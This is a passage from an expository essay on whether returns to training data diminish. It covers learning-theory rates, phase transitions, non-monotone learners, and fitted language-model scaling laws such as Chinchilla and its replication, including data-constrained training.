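The colleague's joke also suggests a way round the theorem: a developer can change the source, for example by adding chemistry textbooks to web pages. The first textbooks may be worth more per token than the last web pages were. Each source still has diminishing returns, but the proof doesn't cover a developer who keeps adding new sources.

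### When the learner chooses what to observe

Stone extends his argument to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. He argues that if the environment is constant, each feedback signal must also be worth less than the last. But a constant environment doesn't guarantee a stationary stream of data, because the learner's choices affect what it observes.

Suppose a system has to find a hidden cut-off between 0 and 1. The cut-off never moves, so the environment is constant. The system can name any number and learn whether the cut-off is higher or lower. If it always names the midpoint of the remaining range, every answer halves the range and supplies exactly one bit, including the thousandth, for which Stone's formula gives 0.0007 bits.

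Most feedback is noisier than this, and few problems divide so neatly. But the game shows that whether returns diminish depends on what we measure. Each answer gives the same amount of information but reduces the error by less than the one before. The remaining range falls by 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, because it can't fall below zero.

### Learning from computation alone

A system can also improve without receiving any information from outside. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the rules of chess and the training algorithm both have short descriptions, yet the trained network contains megabytes of information and plays better than any human.

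The data processing inequality is true, but it concerns information in Shannon's sense, which doesn't account for the work needed to extract it. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so an observer with unlimited computing power could work out those moves without watching a game. AlphaZero's practice games therefore add nothing to what that observer knows. If the inequality limited skill, AlphaZero would have gained nothing from any of its games, rather than gaining less from each additional one. In fact, AlphaZero improved by playing them.

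Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that does. Consider every program P that can assign probabilities to a dataset X within a time limit T. Choose the one that gives the shortest total description,

$$|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right],$$

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the second term is the expected length of the data when encoded with the program's probabilities. The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity of the data, meaning the structure that a learner with this much compute can extract. The second term, the time-bounded entropy, is the part that still looks random to such a learner. For example, the output of a good pseudorandom number generator has almost no epiplexity and almost the maximum time-bounded entropy, even though a short program produced it from a short seed.

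Under these definitions, computation can create information. To show this, Finzi and colleagues trained language models on cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that update repeatedly. A rule sets each cell's next colour based only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The models saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 updates later. Under rule 15, the models learned the answer quickly and there was little structure to extract. Under rule 30, they made no progress. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling as training continued, and the epiplexity was high. The three rules are equally short, so the difference comes from the computation rather than the length of the program that generated the data.

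Someone with enough time could predict rule 54's output by applying the rule 48 times. A model that can't do this has to learn shortcuts, such as recognising patterns that travel along the row and knowing what happens when they collide. In a further experiment, epiplexity rose with compute while models relied on such shortcuts, then dropped abruptly once they had enough compute to work through the updates one by one. So a learner with limited compute may need to learn more than is contained in the process that generated its data.

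Stone's appeal to the data processing inequality is therefore only partly right. A model cannot work out the outcome of an election if nothing in its data bears on it, however much computation it uses, so the training set does set a limit for facts of this kind. But Stone's premise is that the Shannon information in the training set limits the performance of any system, and AlphaZero is a counterexample to that.

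Returns to data still diminish when measured by epiplexity, though. If loss falls as D^(−β), where D is the number of training tokens, Finzi and colleagues estimate that the structure a learner can extract with abundant compute grows as D^(1−β). They cite a β of about 0.28 from the Chinchilla study. Doubling the data then increases the extracted structure by about 65%, so each token adds less than the one before, although each doubling adds more than the previous doubling. This is the power-law growth that Bialek and colleagues described, with ν equal to 0.72.

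This calculation assumes the scaling law, so it can't explain why the law holds or show that it must. Without assuming the law, Finzi and colleagues prove only that, for some sources, epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. Even this result depends on the existence of functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which cryptographers believe exist. They acknowledge that logarithmic growth is far from the power laws they see in some natural data.

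### Scores that stop at 100%

Majumdar's argument avoids information altogether. He imagines a fixed collection of tasks, each with a fixed probability of coming up, and a sequence of ever larger systems. The capability of system n, written U(n), is the probability that it can solve a randomly chosen task. He assumes that each system can still do everything its predecessor could, so the sets of solved tasks are nested, and U(n) never falls. A probability can't exceed 1, so all the gains from the first system onwards must add up to at most 1:

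$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\bigl[U(n+1)-U(n)\bigr]\le 1.$$

The gain from one system to the next must shrink towards zero in the long run, because otherwise infinitely many gains could not have a finite sum.

The proof is correct, and it applies whether each step adds one training example or doubles the entire budget. It therefore implies that gains per doubling must eventually vanish too, which Stone's formula does not. It also implies that at most 100 steps can each raise the score by a percentage point or more. The proof assumes that systems never lose an ability. Without that assumption, individual gains could keep going up and down, but the average gain over n steps still couldn't exceed 1/n.

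However, the theorem doesn't say when the gains start to shrink. Suppose the first system solves about one task in a thousand, and each new generation doubles the odds of success, meaning the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks. The scores then follow a logistic curve, which is shaped like an S:

| New generation | Share of tasks solved | Gain over the previous generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.2% | 0.1 points |
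| 5th | 3.1% | 1.5 points |
| 10th | 50.6% | 16.7 points |
| 15th | 97.0% | 2.8 points |
| 20th | 99.9% | 0.1 points |

For ten generations, each gain is larger than the last. If the first system solved one task in a million instead, the gains would rise for twenty generations. Both sequences satisfy Majumdar's theorem, so nobody could use the theorem to predict when the gains would stop rising. The later fall in gains also depends on how progress is measured. Measured by the odds of success, every generation in the table makes the same progress.

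Majumdar does offer a more quantitative result for prediction tasks. He gives each hypothesis a weight that halves with every extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. System n combines all the hypotheses that need at most n bits. If τₙ is the total weight of the hypotheses that need more than n bits, then moving from system n to the next changes the score by at most 2τₙ. This bound doesn't give a date either, because no general procedure can compute the length of the shortest program, and n measures program length rather than data or spending.

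The score in this result is also odd, because Majumdar averages the loss over the predictor's own probabilities instead of over what happens. A predictor that gave heads a probability of 100% on every toss of a fair coin would get a perfect score, despite being wrong half the time. The bound therefore limits how much a predictor's confidence can change from one system to the next, which may have little to do with its accuracy.

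The paper's theorems from logic add no limit on the rate of progress. They show that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some sentences undecided. Majumdar says his proof of diminishing gains doesn't use these theorems. The undecided sentences might also make up a negligible share of the tasks anyone wants solved, and U(n) could then come arbitrarily close to 1.

The most important assumption in practice is that the collection of tasks is fixed. Suppose a system solves 90% of what its users ask for, so a successor can gain at most 10 points on those tasks. Its users then start bringing it harder work, of which it solves only 20%. If the harder work makes up half of all requests, the score drops to 55% and the room for improvement grows from 10 points to 45, although the system hasn't changed. Majumdar leaves to future work the case where task distributions change as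 systems improve.

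## Can more data bring sudden gains, or make a learner worse?

The proofs that gains from more data must vanish in the long run don't determine how a learner's error changes along the way. For some learning problems the error falls exponentially, for others it barely changes and then drops to zero, and for a few simple learners it rises for a while as more data are added.

### Exponential, linear or arbitrarily slow

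Bousquet and colleagues worked out which learning curves are possible for a family of rules when, unlike in PAC theory, the data source stays fixed. They assume that the target is realisable, meaning that the family contains rules with error as close to zero as we like. A family is then learnable at rate R if some learner satisfies, on every such source and for every n,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{error after } n \text{ examples}]\le C\,R(cn),$$

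where the positive constants C and c may differ from one source to another. They proved that, apart from a few trivial cases, the best rate for any family is one of three:

- *Exponential*, e^(−n): each further batch of a fixed size cuts the error by at least a constant factor, roughly speaking.
- *Linear*, 1/n: twice the data halves the error.
- *Arbitrarily slow*: the error tends to zero, but no rate is safe to promise. Whatever the learner and however slow the promised rate, on some source the error exceeds it infinitely often.

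Any family with a finite number of rules has an exponential learning rate. Suppose there are 1,000 rules, and each wrong rule is wrong on at least 1% of cases. The chance that any wrong rule fits all n examples is at most 1,000 × 0.99ⁿ, which is about 4% after 1,000 examples and about two in a million after 2,000. Cut-off rules on the real line have a linear rate, and the family of all measurable rules has an arbitrarily slow one.

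Some infinite families can also be learned at an exponential rate. If the cut-off must be a positive whole number, a single positive example at 10 leaves only ten candidates. If it can be any real number, infinitely many candidates remain between any two examples, however close.

Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, dropped the assumption that the target is realisable and studied the excess error over the best rule in the family. For finite families, this excess still falls exponentially. For infinite ones, it falls almost exponentially, slightly faster than 1/√n, or arbitrarily slowly. An exponential rate is possible even with noisy data because the gap between two rules' error rates stays fixed as the sample grows. Suppose there are only two rules, with error rates of 50% and 51%. Telling them apart takes about 10,000 cases. If we test one rule and put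 the dividing line at 50.5%, the chance of mistaking it for the other is about one in six with 10,000 cases, one in 1,300 with 100,000, and less than one in 10²³ with a million.

These rates apply only once the sample is large enough, and the constants may make that size unrealistic. A neural network on a digital computer belongs to a finite family, because each parameter has finitely many possible values, so its optimal rate is exponential. But if a yes-or-no classifier has Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, and wrong rules err on at least 1% of cases, the counting argument above gives no guarantee until the sample reaches about 77 trillion examples.

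### Fast learners run out of gains first

The exponential curve is the best of the three, and its absolute gains also vanish soonest. Suppose three hypothetical learners all start with an error of 50%. The first learner's error halves with every 100 examples. After n examples, the second learner's error is 50% divided by (1 + n/100), and the third's is 50% divided by (1 + n/100)^0.1.

| Learning curve | Error after 1,000 examples | Gain from the next 100 | Error after 10,000 examples | Gain from the next 100 |
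|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.05% | 0.02 points | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Exponent 1 | 4.5% | 0.38 points | 0.50% | 0.005 points |
| Exponent 0.1 | 39.3% | 0.34 points | 31.5% | 0.03 points |

After 10,000 examples, the slowest learner gains the most from another hundred, because most of its error remains. Gains that shrink quickly may therefore mean that a learner has little left to learn. To tell whether returns are poor, we also need to know how much excess loss remains.

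### The margin condition

Classification can also be fast when few cases are borderline. Let η(x) be the probability that the correct label for input x is "yes". The best possible classifier answers "yes" whenever η(x) is above one half. A condition associated with the statistician Alexandre Tsybakov, called the margin condition, limits how often η(x) comes close to one half:

$$P\bigl(0<|\eta(X)-\tfrac12|\le t\bigr)\le C\,t^{\alpha}\quad\text{for all } t>0.$$

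A larger α means fewer borderline inputs, and α = 0 assumes nothing.

Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, studied classifiers that estimate η(x) and then choose a label by whether the estimate is above or below one half. If the estimates are typically off by δ, the classifier errs mainly where η(x) is within δ of one half. At most about δ^α of inputs are that close. A wrong answer on one of them adds at most 2δ to the excess error, since the two labels are almost equally likely. The excess error is therefore at most about δ^(1+α).

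If η depends on one measurement and has two derivatives, δ falls as n^(−0.4). Without the margin condition, the guaranteed excess error falls at the same rate. With α = 1, which holds if η crosses one half at a steady slope, it falls as n^(−0.8), so halving it takes 2.4 times the data instead of 5.7 times. Earlier work had led to the conjecture that 1/n was the best possible rate under the margin condition. Audibert and Tsybakov disproved it by constructing classifiers whose excess error falls faster than 1/n.

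The condition helps only with choosing labels. It does not make the estimates of η(x) more accurate, and cross-entropy penalises errors in those estimates, so the condition would not make a language model's loss fall faster.

### Sudden drops

Physicists found learners whose error drops abruptly, rather than improving steadily as all these rates suggest. They used statistical mechanics, the physics of systems with very many parts, to calculate learning curves for networks with many weights. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, found that if the weights vary continuously and the network responds smoothly, error eventually follows an inverse power law. Without that smoothness, a network learning a rule it can represent exactly can jump from poor to perfect performance.

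The standard example is a perceptron with binary weights. It multiplies each input by a weight of +1 or −1, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the total. A "teacher" perceptron with hidden weights labels random inputs, and a student tries to recover those weights. Physicists calculated that the lowest achievable error would drop abruptly to zero at about 1.25 examples per weight. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues proved this in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017), putting the threshold at about 1.249. According to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), below this threshold exponentially many settings of the weights fit the examples, while above it only the teacher's weights do.

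In *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, Haussler, Kearns and colleagues explain such drops by counting the rivals at each level of error. With 1,000 weights, changing one weight changes the answer for 2% of inputs, so no rival has an error between zero and 2%. About 10¹⁸² rivals differ from the teacher in 150 weights, and each is wrong on 25% of inputs. Each therefore has a 75% chance of giving the teacher's answer on a new example, so every example eliminates about a quarter of those left. On average, about 42,000 remain after 1,400 examples. After 1,500, the expected number remaining is about 0.00000001.

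Haussler and colleagues use this method to show that, for large N, any student that fits its examples is almost certain to be perfect when there are more than 1.448 examples per weight. Their threshold is higher than the true one because rare training sets leave a huge number of survivors, which inflates the average count.

The drop depends on special conditions. Barbier and colleagues found that it disappears if the non-zero weights come from a bell curve instead of being +1 or −1. Haussler and colleagues studied a variant in which the student's family of rules excludes the teacher, and their bound no longer has a jump once the best rule in the family errs on more than about 1.2% of inputs. Ordinary text prediction is far from these conditions, since nobody can predict text perfectly and a language model's weights vary almost continuously.

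### Parity: each gain twice the last

In some problems, the gains from more data grow until the task is solved. Suppose each input is a random string of 20 bits, and its label is whether the number of 1s in certain hidden positions is odd or even. There are 2²⁰ possible sets of positions, and we consider them all equally likely before seeing any data.

Each example is an equation about the hidden set. If we know the labels of two strings, we can work out the label of a third string that has 1s exactly where the first two differ. The third label is even if the first two match and odd otherwise. We can combine more strings in the same way. For any string that is not a combination of earlier ones, exactly half of the remaining candidate sets give "odd" and half give "even", so we can only guess.

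Call an example independent if we could not already have worked out its label. After m independent examples, we can work out the labels of 2^m of the 2²⁰ strings. The lowest possible error is therefore

$$\tfrac12\left(1-2^{\,m-20}\right).$$

| Independent examples seen | Lowest possible error | Gain from the latest one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49.95% | 0.02 points |
| 15 | 48.4% | 0.8 points |
| 18 | 37.5% | 6.25 points |
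| 19 | 25% | 12.5 points |
| 20 | 0 | 25 points |

Each independent example reduces the error by twice as much as the one before. The last example accounts for half of the total reduction, and the last ten account for 99.9% of it. After ten examples, a learner would have half of the information needed to identify the hidden set, but its error would barely have fallen. With random strings, collecting 20 independent examples takes about 21.6 examples on average.

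This is consistent with the earlier proof that an ideal predictor's excess loss never rises and tends to zero. The excess cross-entropy loss here is 1 − 2^(m−20) bits, which falls at every step. The proof does not require each fall to be smaller than the last. So parity is a counterexample to the per-unit claim as a general law, although the gains must stop once the error reaches zero.

### When more data make a learner worse

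Many standard learners, unlike an ideal predictor, choose the parameters that minimise the loss on the training data. Loog, Viering and Mey (2019) proved in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* that the expected loss of such learners can rise with more data, even if they have only one parameter.

One of their examples is a learner that predicts y as w times x and chooses the w with the smallest squared error on its training data. Nearly every case has x = 0.1 and y = 1, but one in 100,000 has x = 1 and y = 1. Trained only on common cases, the learner chooses w = 10, which is wrong only for the rare case. If a small training set includes a rare case, the learner chooses a w close to 1 and predicts about 0.1 for the common cases instead of 1. A larger training set is more likely to include a rare case, but it takes about a hundred common cases to have as much influence on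 w as one rare case. The expected loss therefore rises by 24% as the training set grows from one example to 99, and then begins to fall.

Loog and colleagues proved that this can happen to linear models trained with squared loss, absolute loss or hinge loss (the loss used in support vector machines). For any sample size, there is a data source on which one more example raises the expected loss. This effect is separate from double descent, which occurs when a model has about as many parameters as examples. It is also consistent with PAC theory, because the actual loss can rise while staying below an upper bound that falls as the sample grows. Regularisation, which penalises large parameters and often stabilises learning, doesn't always prevent the effect. In one of their examples, the loss falls steadily with more data only when regularisation is left out.

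Loog and colleagues also proved that estimating the variance of a normal distribution can get worse with more data. This is consistent with Sellke and Yin's proof that every observation helps, because Sellke and Yin assume the data really are normal, while Loog and colleagues allow any distribution on the same range. Even then, more data does not worsen an estimate of the mean under squared loss, provided the data are bounded.

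A learner can avoid getting worse with more data by ignoring it, but then it never improves. In 1996 Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi conjectured that no classification method could reach the lowest possible error on every source without sometimes getting worse on average as data was added. Pestov refuted the conjecture in 2021 for problems with two labels. *Making Learners (More) Monotone* (2019) had already offered a partial remedy, an algorithm whose decisions made the learner worse less than 1% of the time on a set of handwritten digits.

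Bousquet, Daniely and colleagues then showed in *Monotone Learning* (2022) how to convert any classification learner into one whose expected error never rises with more data. Their method trains the original learner on part of the data and again on a larger part, then compares the two classifiers on held-out examples. The comparison will sometimes favour the worse classifier, which would raise the expected error. To compensate, the method deliberately adds random mistakes to its answers and reduces them as the sample grows, by enough to outweigh the risk of switching to a worse classifier. Random mistakes could improve a classifier that is wrong more than half the time, so with two labels the method first checks whether reversing every answer would be better.

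With m examples, the converted learner's error is about what the original's was at some sample size between roughly m/30 and m, plus an extra error of at most order √(log m / m). If we ignore the constant factor, that bound is about 0.4 percentage points at a million examples. It shrinks more slowly than 1/m, so a learner with a linear or exponential rate could lose that rate in the conversion. The theorem covers only classification error, so it gives no guarantee for the squared-loss example or for cross-entropy.

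## How fast does loss fall in trained language models?

None of these theorems determines the exponent for a neural network trained on text, so researchers have measured it by fitting scaling laws to the losses of many trained models. The best-known studies date from 2017 to 2022 and used models much smaller than current ones, but later scaling laws build on their formulas.

### The early exponents

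Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, surveyed earlier studies of learning curves and found that most gave an exponent of 0.5 or 1. When they estimated the bias of a weighted coin by counting flips, the error fell with an exponent of 0.5, but neural networks improved more slowly. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) reports that Hestness and colleagues found a consistent power law in vision, language and speech tasks, with exponents well below 0.5.

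In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues fitted power laws to the loss of language models, with no floor on the loss, and found exponents of about 0.095 for data, 0.076 for parameters and 0.050 for compute. With those exponents, halving the loss takes about 1,500 times the data, 9,000 times the parameters or a million times the compute.

Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, criticised Kaplan and colleagues for training every model on the same number of tokens with the same learning-rate schedule, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. A model does best if its steps shrink to their smallest size just as training ends. A loss recorded partway through a long schedule is therefore higher than the loss the same model would have reached in a shorter run whose schedule ended at that point. Most of the models were also small, many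 with fewer than 100 million parameters.

These choices affected the study's recommendations. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as many tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow by a factor of about 3.2. Differences in how parameters are counted also explain much of the disagreement. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) came close to both recommendations with the same set of two-layer models, depending on whether they counted the embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers.

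### Chinchilla's loss, term by term

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β and published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, these constants give

$$L\approx 1.69+\frac{406.4}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.28}}\approx 1.69+0.083+0.163\approx 1.94\ \text{nats per token}.$$

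A loss of 1.94 nats corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about seven equally likely tokens, and the floor of 1.69 nats corresponds to choosing among 5.4. By this estimate, nearly nine tenths of the loss is irreducible, and limited data accounts for about two thirds of the rest.

Doubling Chinchilla's training tokens would lower its predicted loss by 0.029 nats, and doubling its parameters would lower it by 0.018. Doing both would take four times the compute and lower the loss by 0.046. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.99. Chinchilla used about the same compute as Gopher but divided it differently between parameters and tokens, which lowered the predicted loss by 0.057 nats, more than quadrupling Chinchilla's compute would. Chinchilla also outperformed Gopher on a wide range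 of tasks.

If a developer always divides compute in the best way, the formula implies that excess loss falls as a power of compute with exponent αβ/(α+β), which is 0.15 here. Halving the excess loss takes about 90 times the compute. That is a large increase, but far smaller than the factor of a million from 2020, which was for halving the whole loss.

### The constants change

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce these constants. They didn't have the original measurements, so they recovered them from a published chart. Each dot's position on the chart gave a model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss. The published formula fitted the recovered data badly.

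One reason was that the original study rounded its exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28. Because the formula raises the number of training tokens to that power, the rounding alone changes the data term by 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped before it found the best constants, as a lead author of the study confirmed. This fault also made the published confidence intervals far too narrow. By the square-root law, intervals that narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and the study had fewer than 500.

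Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs with unusually high losses and very few tokens per parameter, then repeated the fit with those runs included. The table applies each set of constants to Chinchilla:

| | Published constants | Replication | Replication with the five outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.69 | 1.82 | 1.89 |
| Data exponent, β | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Parameter term | 0.083 | 0.082 | 0.084 |
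| Data term | 0.163 | 0.075 | 0.041 |
| Total loss | 1.94 | 1.97 | 2.01 |
| Data needed to halve the data term | 12 times | 7 times | 5 times |

The totals differ by only 4%, but the data terms differ by a factor of four, because a higher floor leaves less of the loss for the data term. Predicting how far the loss would fall with more text requires the data term, which the fits determine least well. In the last column, the standard error of the constant B is about five times B.

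The practical advice is more reliable than the constants. The replication implies about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla used, whereas the published constants implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in several ways and also found that the advice still applied.

### How far this is from classical theory

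The classical formula d/(2n) gives an excess loss of 0.025 nats for Chinchilla. The published data term is 6.5 times as large, and the replicated one is three times as large. With ten times the tokens, the classical value would fall to 0.0025, the published term to 0.086, and the replicated term to 0.032. The published term would then be 34 times the classical value, and the replicated term 13 times.

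Below about 100 billion tokens, the classical figure is larger than the data term in the published fit, and above that it is smaller. At 10 billion tokens, the classical formula gives 3.5 nats and the fitted data term is 0.65. The classical formula isn't meant for cases with fewer examples than parameters, so this doesn't refute the theorem. But it does show that d/(2n) is neither an upper nor a lower bound for these models.

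If training only refined estimates of a fixed set of 70 billion parameters, loss would fall much faster with more text than it does in language models. The slower fall is closer to the nonparametric curves, where the number of things to estimate grows with the data.

Some of the gap comes from unfinished optimisation rather than estimation, though. Hoffmann and colleagues include the resulting extra loss in the data term, because a model takes a limited number of training steps and normally sees each token once. From theory, they expected exponents of about 0.5 for parameters, at least in two-layer networks, and at most 0.5 for data. Both fitted values were lower, and they urged developers to find training methods that raise them.

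### Why the floor changes the exponent

Suppose loss follows L = L∞ + AX^(−a), and someone fits a power law without a floor. The fitted exponent will be close to the proportional rate at which the total loss falls,

$$-\frac{d\ln L}{d\ln X}=a\,\frac{L-L_\infty}{L}.$$

If half of the loss is excess, a true exponent of 0.3 looks like 0.15. In the worked example, with model size fixed, only 8% of the loss depends on data, so the data exponent of 0.28 looks like 0.024. The apparent exponent keeps shrinking as the model improves, even though the true exponent stays the same.

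Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the losses of six publicly released Pythia models, all trained on 300 billion tokens, with and without a floor. Leaving out the floor nearly halved the fitted exponent for parameters and increased the fit's mean squared error almost tenfold. The total loss should therefore curve on a plot with logarithmic axes, although people usually draw a straight line through it.

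Nobody has trained a model with no excess loss, so E is an extrapolation, and fitting it doesn't settle the matter. An error of 0.1 nats in E would be more than half of the excess loss that the replication estimates for Chinchilla. The fitted floor also depends on the models in the study. Barkeshli and colleagues got 2.80 nats for two-layer models that could process only 100 tokens at a time. Such models can't use anything earlier in a document, so part of that floor must come from the models rather than the text.

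The data exponent may vary with model size. When Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla data separately for each model size, the data exponents mostly ranged from 0.3 to 0.6, and the average squared error was about a sixth of the single formula's. More flexible fits always follow the data more closely, but ordinary regression methods also predicted held-out runs better than the formula, with almost half the squared error. They estimated a compute exponent of 0.16, between the 0.15 from the published constants and the 0.18 from the replication. Estimates from these methods differ much less for returns to compute than for returns to data.

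### When the unique text runs out

Chinchilla's formula assumes that every token is new. But developers often train on some text more than once, and Chinchilla's own training included about 3.4 passes over Wikipedia. According to *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026), early experiments found that repeating even a small fraction of the training text could make a model worse.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, studied what happens when a developer repeats the whole dataset. They replaced the number of tokens in the formula with an effective number,

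$$\hat D=U\left[1+R^*\left(1-e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right],$$

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra passes over them, and R* is a fitted constant. If R* is 15, for example, four passes are worth about as much as 3.7 datasets of fresh text, sixteen passes are worth 10.5, and no number of passes is worth more than 16. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) sums up the finding: modest repetition is nearly as good as fresh data, but the value of further repetition eventually decays.

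In this formula more repetition never hurts. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that it does. They trained hundreds of models, with up to a billion parameters, for up to 16 passes over 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens. The simplest version of their law counts repeated tokens as fresh ones but adds a penalty for overfitting:

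$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{[U(1+R)]^{\beta}}+P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}.$$

The benefit of each extra pass shrinks, while the penalty, P × R × N/U, grows steadily. Loss therefore falls and then rises, and the rise starts after fewer passes when the model is large or the dataset is small. More detailed fits suggest that each pass adds a larger penalty than the last.

They then tested this law against the older ones by training models with the settings each law gave. With 500 million unique tokens and 10¹⁹ operations, Chinchilla's formula gave 390 million parameters and eight passes over the data, and the model's perplexity (e raised to the loss) was 18.95. With twice the compute, the formula gave 700 million parameters and ten passes, and the model was worse, with a perplexity of 20.44. For the larger budget, the new law gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and that model's perplexity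 was 17.73. Its loss was 0.14 nats lower than the 700-million-parameter model's, a difference three times what Chinchilla would have gained from four times its compute.

Regularisation also helps. *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (2025) studied how to get the lowest loss from a fixed dataset when compute is effectively unlimited. Recent work on that question found that the best weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, is about ten times the usual setting or more. One explanation comes from experiments by Lovelace and colleagues, in which a tenfold increase in weight decay cut the overfitting coefficient P by about 70%.

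Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, propose a law that separates unique examples, D, from the total number seen, T:

$$L=E+(L_0-E)\frac{h}{1+h},\qquad h=\frac{a}{N^\alpha}+\frac{b}{T^\beta}+\frac{cN^\gamma}{D^\delta}.$$

Here L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, which is 10.4 nats for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. When there are no data, this formula gives a loss of L₀, whereas Chinchilla's gives an infinite loss. The last term in h depends only on the model's size and the number of unique examples, so further training cannot remove it. For any finite dataset, the best achievable loss gets worse beyond some model size, even with unlimited compute. On a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, that size was about 250,000 parameters.

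Extra passes never do harm in this law, but they can in Lovelace and colleagues' study, because the two studies use different losses. Lovelace and colleagues use the loss at the end of training, while Bryant and Liu use the lowest loss at any point in training, assuming that a developer would stop there. A developer who does so avoids the damage from extra passes but gains nothing from them.

Text is often scarce in particular subjects or languages rather than overall. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) studies mixtures in which one source is plentiful and the others are scarce. It cites evidence that good text in a second language can partly make up for a shortage in the first. The value of another token therefore depends on what else is in the mixture, which a single exponent for "data" does not capture.

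### Are exponents this small a wall?

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, argue that with exponents like those of Kaplan and colleagues, scaling is a hopeless way to make language models reliable enough for science. They compare language models with Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity by averaging random trials. Its error follows the square-root law, so reducing it tenfold takes 100 times the compute, which scientists already consider a lot. With an exponent of 0.1, the same reduction takes ten billion times the compute. For electrical power they use an exponent of 0.05, so the same reduction takes 10²⁰ times the power.

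They formally define a wall as the point where the exponent changes sign and more resources make the results worse. Their example is a computer calculating the slope of a curve from two nearby points. Moving the points closer together improves the answer until rounding errors take over and make it worse. Despite the title, they accept that language models are "wall-free, for now" and don't claim that progress has stopped. They consider the debate about a wall comparatively unimportant because they think the exponents are so small that further improvement would take too many resources anyway.

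The figure of ten billion holds only if the whole loss is reducible error. If the floor is near 1.7 nats, no amount of compute can reduce a loss of 1.94 nats tenfold. For excess loss, the part above the floor, exponents of 0.15 to 0.18 imply that a tenfold reduction takes between 400,000 and 3 million times the compute. That is still too large an increase to make in one step, but the 70-fold increase in compute that Forethought reports between GPT-3 and GPT-4 would cut excess loss roughly in half.

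In a follow-up paper, *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) reply that the floor makes matters worse. They show that the "running exponent", the apparent exponent of the total loss, falls towards zero as the floor comes to dominate. If the floor is 1% of the starting loss and the true exponent is one third, the floor starts to dominate once the resource has grown about a millionfold. They conclude that the higher exponents from the Chinchilla study are irrelevant to models of modern size.

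Their algebra is right, but the running exponent is a poor measure of efficiency. For example, a learner might have a floor of 1.69 nats and an excess loss of 1/n after n examples, the fastest of the standard parametric rates. After 100 examples, its total loss is 1.70 nats and its running exponent is about 0.006. By this measure it looks far worse than any language model, but it has almost nothing left to learn. A low running exponent can mean that learning is slow or that it is nearly complete, and telling which requires an estimate of the floor.

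Succi and colleagues also object that a sound numerical method should approach the exact answer as resources grow, and that machine learning shouldn't be exempt. For text, the exact answer is the true probabilities, and even a model that predicted them would have a loss of E. The standard makes sense if we apply it to the excess loss.

The word "wall" doesn't fit a power law, because every doubling removes the same fraction of the excess loss and progress never suddenly becomes harder. A budget can still run out, but where that happens depends on prices, income and how much improvement someone needs. Coveney and Succi's argument has merit if the goal is a tenfold reduction in error. They concede that loss is not a true measure of error, since a slightly wrong prediction of the next word often doesn't matter. How loss relates to what a model can do is a separate question.

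### Fitted laws can bend

A forecast about ten billion times the compute also assumes that the law holds over ten more orders of magnitude. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem, and the original data already show signs that the law is local. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate lines to the low, middle and high thirds of their compute range and got different predictions from each. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that Chinchilla's formula describes the full dataset well but predicts poorly when fitted only to runs that used less compute, and that the errors grow as the compute gap between the fitted and predicted runs widens.

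In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2023) included such bends in their formula. On logarithmic axes, the curve consists of nearly straight segments joined by smooth bends. It has three constants, plus three more for each bend. They used it to fit cases that no single power law can describe, such as double descent, in which error rises and then falls again, and arithmetic tasks on which models barely improve for a long time and then improve sharply.

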